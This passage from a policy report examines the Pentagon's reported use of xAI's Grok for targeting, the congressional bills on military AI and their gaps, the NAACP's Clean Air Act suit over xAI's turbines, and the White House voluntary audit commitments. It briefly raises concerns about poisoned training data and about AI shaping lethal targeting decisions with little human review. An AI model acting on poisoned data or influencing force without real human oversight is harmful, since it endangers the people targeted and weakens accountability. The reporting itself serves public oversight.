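The House bill relies more on the Pentagon to write the rules. Section 1524 would require a new version of the weapons directive that also covers AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That describes much of Grok's reported work. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in the Iran war had been asking software to choose the means of attack as well as to build the kill chains. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee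 on cyber and information technology also proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which could shorten the time available for the checks in section 1524.

### Other bills and the gaps they leave

Several senators introduced separate bills, and the committee borrowed from some of them. None appears to have become law on its own.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
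| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Require reviews and testing; the Senate committee's draft largely follows it |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Make a named commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement, and protect whistleblowers |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban three uses, with a possible waiver for autonomous weapons |
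| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Ban certain uses, including nuclear targeting, and require reports to Congress |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Make the military keep records about targeting and ensure operators understand their systems |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Study whether AI weakens the skills of military staff |

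An autonomous weapon could qualify for Slotkin's waiver only if it made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. The image recognition in early versions of Maven would have failed that test. In tests cited by Just Security, it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Nobody outside the Pentagon can run that comparison for Grok, and the waiver would not apply to Grok as long as a person selects the targets.

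ARI (2026), an advocacy group, had warned that the Pentagon could drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without a vote in Congress. Putting the phrase into law would prevent that. But none of the bills specifies how much time an officer needs to review a target. The provisions that Just Security and the Arms Control Association describe also do not require the Pentagon to give Congress its AI contracts or to stop using the "all lawful use" standard.

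Some rules on AI contracts are already in force. According to Lawfare, the NDAA for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI models and to set security standards that will become requirements in relevant procurement contracts. Good standards could address some of the reported worries about leaks and poisoned data. It is unclear whether the standards will bind xAI, because an "other transaction" is not a procurement contract in the usual legal sense.

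### The NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines

Stanley's declaration about Grok's military work arose from a dispute over air pollution. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act. They alleged that the companies had installed and run 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025, without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The turbines power Colossus 2, one of xAI's data centres in the Memphis area.

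The number of turbines kept growing. Bot Mutiny cites court filings that put it at 57 by June, while the NAACP's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) counted 59. The NAACP estimated that the plant could emit more than 5,300 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when regulators have not acted. xAI argued that its turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt from permits, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that such lawsuits are unconstitutional.

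On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, citing Stanley's declaration that Grok was vital to national security. The government also argued, much more broadly, that its decision not to act against a company should override a private lawsuit because it is the main enforcer of federal environmental law, E&E News reported.

The NAACP replied the next day that "there is no national security exemption to these Clean Air Act claims". It pointed out that the Justice Department had not disputed the pollution, and warned that companies could win protection from the law by doing favours for the government. The word "these" matters because the act lets a president temporarily exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants on national security grounds, if the technology to meet those limits is unavailable. That power does not extend to construction permits, which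 suggests that Congress considered national security and chose a narrow exception.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the lawsuit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, in a new complaint, the government asked her to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

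In the latest known ruling, on 30 October, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She also found that citizens who sue in their own name are "not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). That reasoning weakens the government's new complaint, which relies on much the same view of executive power that she rejected. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

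The government had also asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Brown's, to pause the lawsuit. On 12 October xAI filed a brief supporting that request, in which the company said that the military relied on Grok for targeting.

### How military reliance became a legal defence

The military's use of Grok gave the government an argument for ending a lawsuit against xAI, even though the Pentagon's agreement with the company contains no known promise to protect it from environmental law. Residents who object to the air quality in Southaven now face claims about a war in the Middle East. The same argument could help any supplier whose product becomes important to the military, especially one that builds its own power plants, as xAI has done.

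The argument has failed so far, though Brown's rulings dealt with who may sue and whether the government can stop them, not with how much the military needs Grok. Military need could count for more if the NAACP wins and asks her to shut down the turbines, because a judge considering such an order weighs the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that a lower court had placed on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales, largely because it gave more weight to the training.

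The government would have a harder case than the Navy had. It would need to show that stopping the turbines would harm the military, but the military's copy of Grok may run on separate hardware elsewhere. xAI could also obtain permits, install pollution controls or buy power from another source.

The lawsuit also revealed facts that Warren had been unable to get. In March she had asked whether the Pentagon planned to put Grok into critical operational systems. Stanley did not mention Grok in his May testimony to Congress, but his declaration in the pollution lawsuit a month later listed targeting among Grok's uses. In a July letter, sent three weeks after the declaration, Warren was still asking whether the Pentagon used AI to select targets.

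The government chose to disclose this through Stanley, without a court order, because it helped xAI's case. It could leave out the dates, error rates and contract terms that might have hurt that case. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed far more about the Pentagon's dealings with a supplier because Anthropic and the government were opponents, and each had reasons to produce documents. xAI and the government are on the same side, so the NAACP has to press for the missing information.

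Now that the government has joined the case, the NAACP may have a better chance of getting information, because it can ask the government for documents and written answers that bear on its claims. The government can object that a request is irrelevant to air permits, or invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The contract might stay secret even if Brown examined parts of it in private.

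The NAACP can sue because its members breathe the air near the turbines. Most people affected by Grok's military use could not bring a similar case, because secrecy would keep them from knowing about the use.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, xAI's owner, joined other AI companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. SpaceX, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

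An outside auditor could examine several of the weaknesses that Grok's public failures exposed. The auditor could check who at xAI may change the model's standing instructions, how the company screens training data from X, and whether staff test each version before release. Because the Pentagon's versions are based on the commercial ones, better controls at xAI would probably help military users too.

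It is unclear whether the commitments cover government versions of Grok. Even if they do, an auditor without a security clearance could not inspect classified test results. The companies' promises also do not bind the Pentagon, which decides what records the model can search and how carefully people check its answers.

Enforcement is also weak because the commitments are voluntary, and the administration that would press SpaceX to keep them depends on Grok and has gone to court to protect xAI. The audits would reach classified use only if the January standards included government versions and the Pentagon gave cleared auditors access to its systems. An audit firm that already does defence work could start fairly quickly, but a new one might wait a long time for clearance, as Anthropic did.
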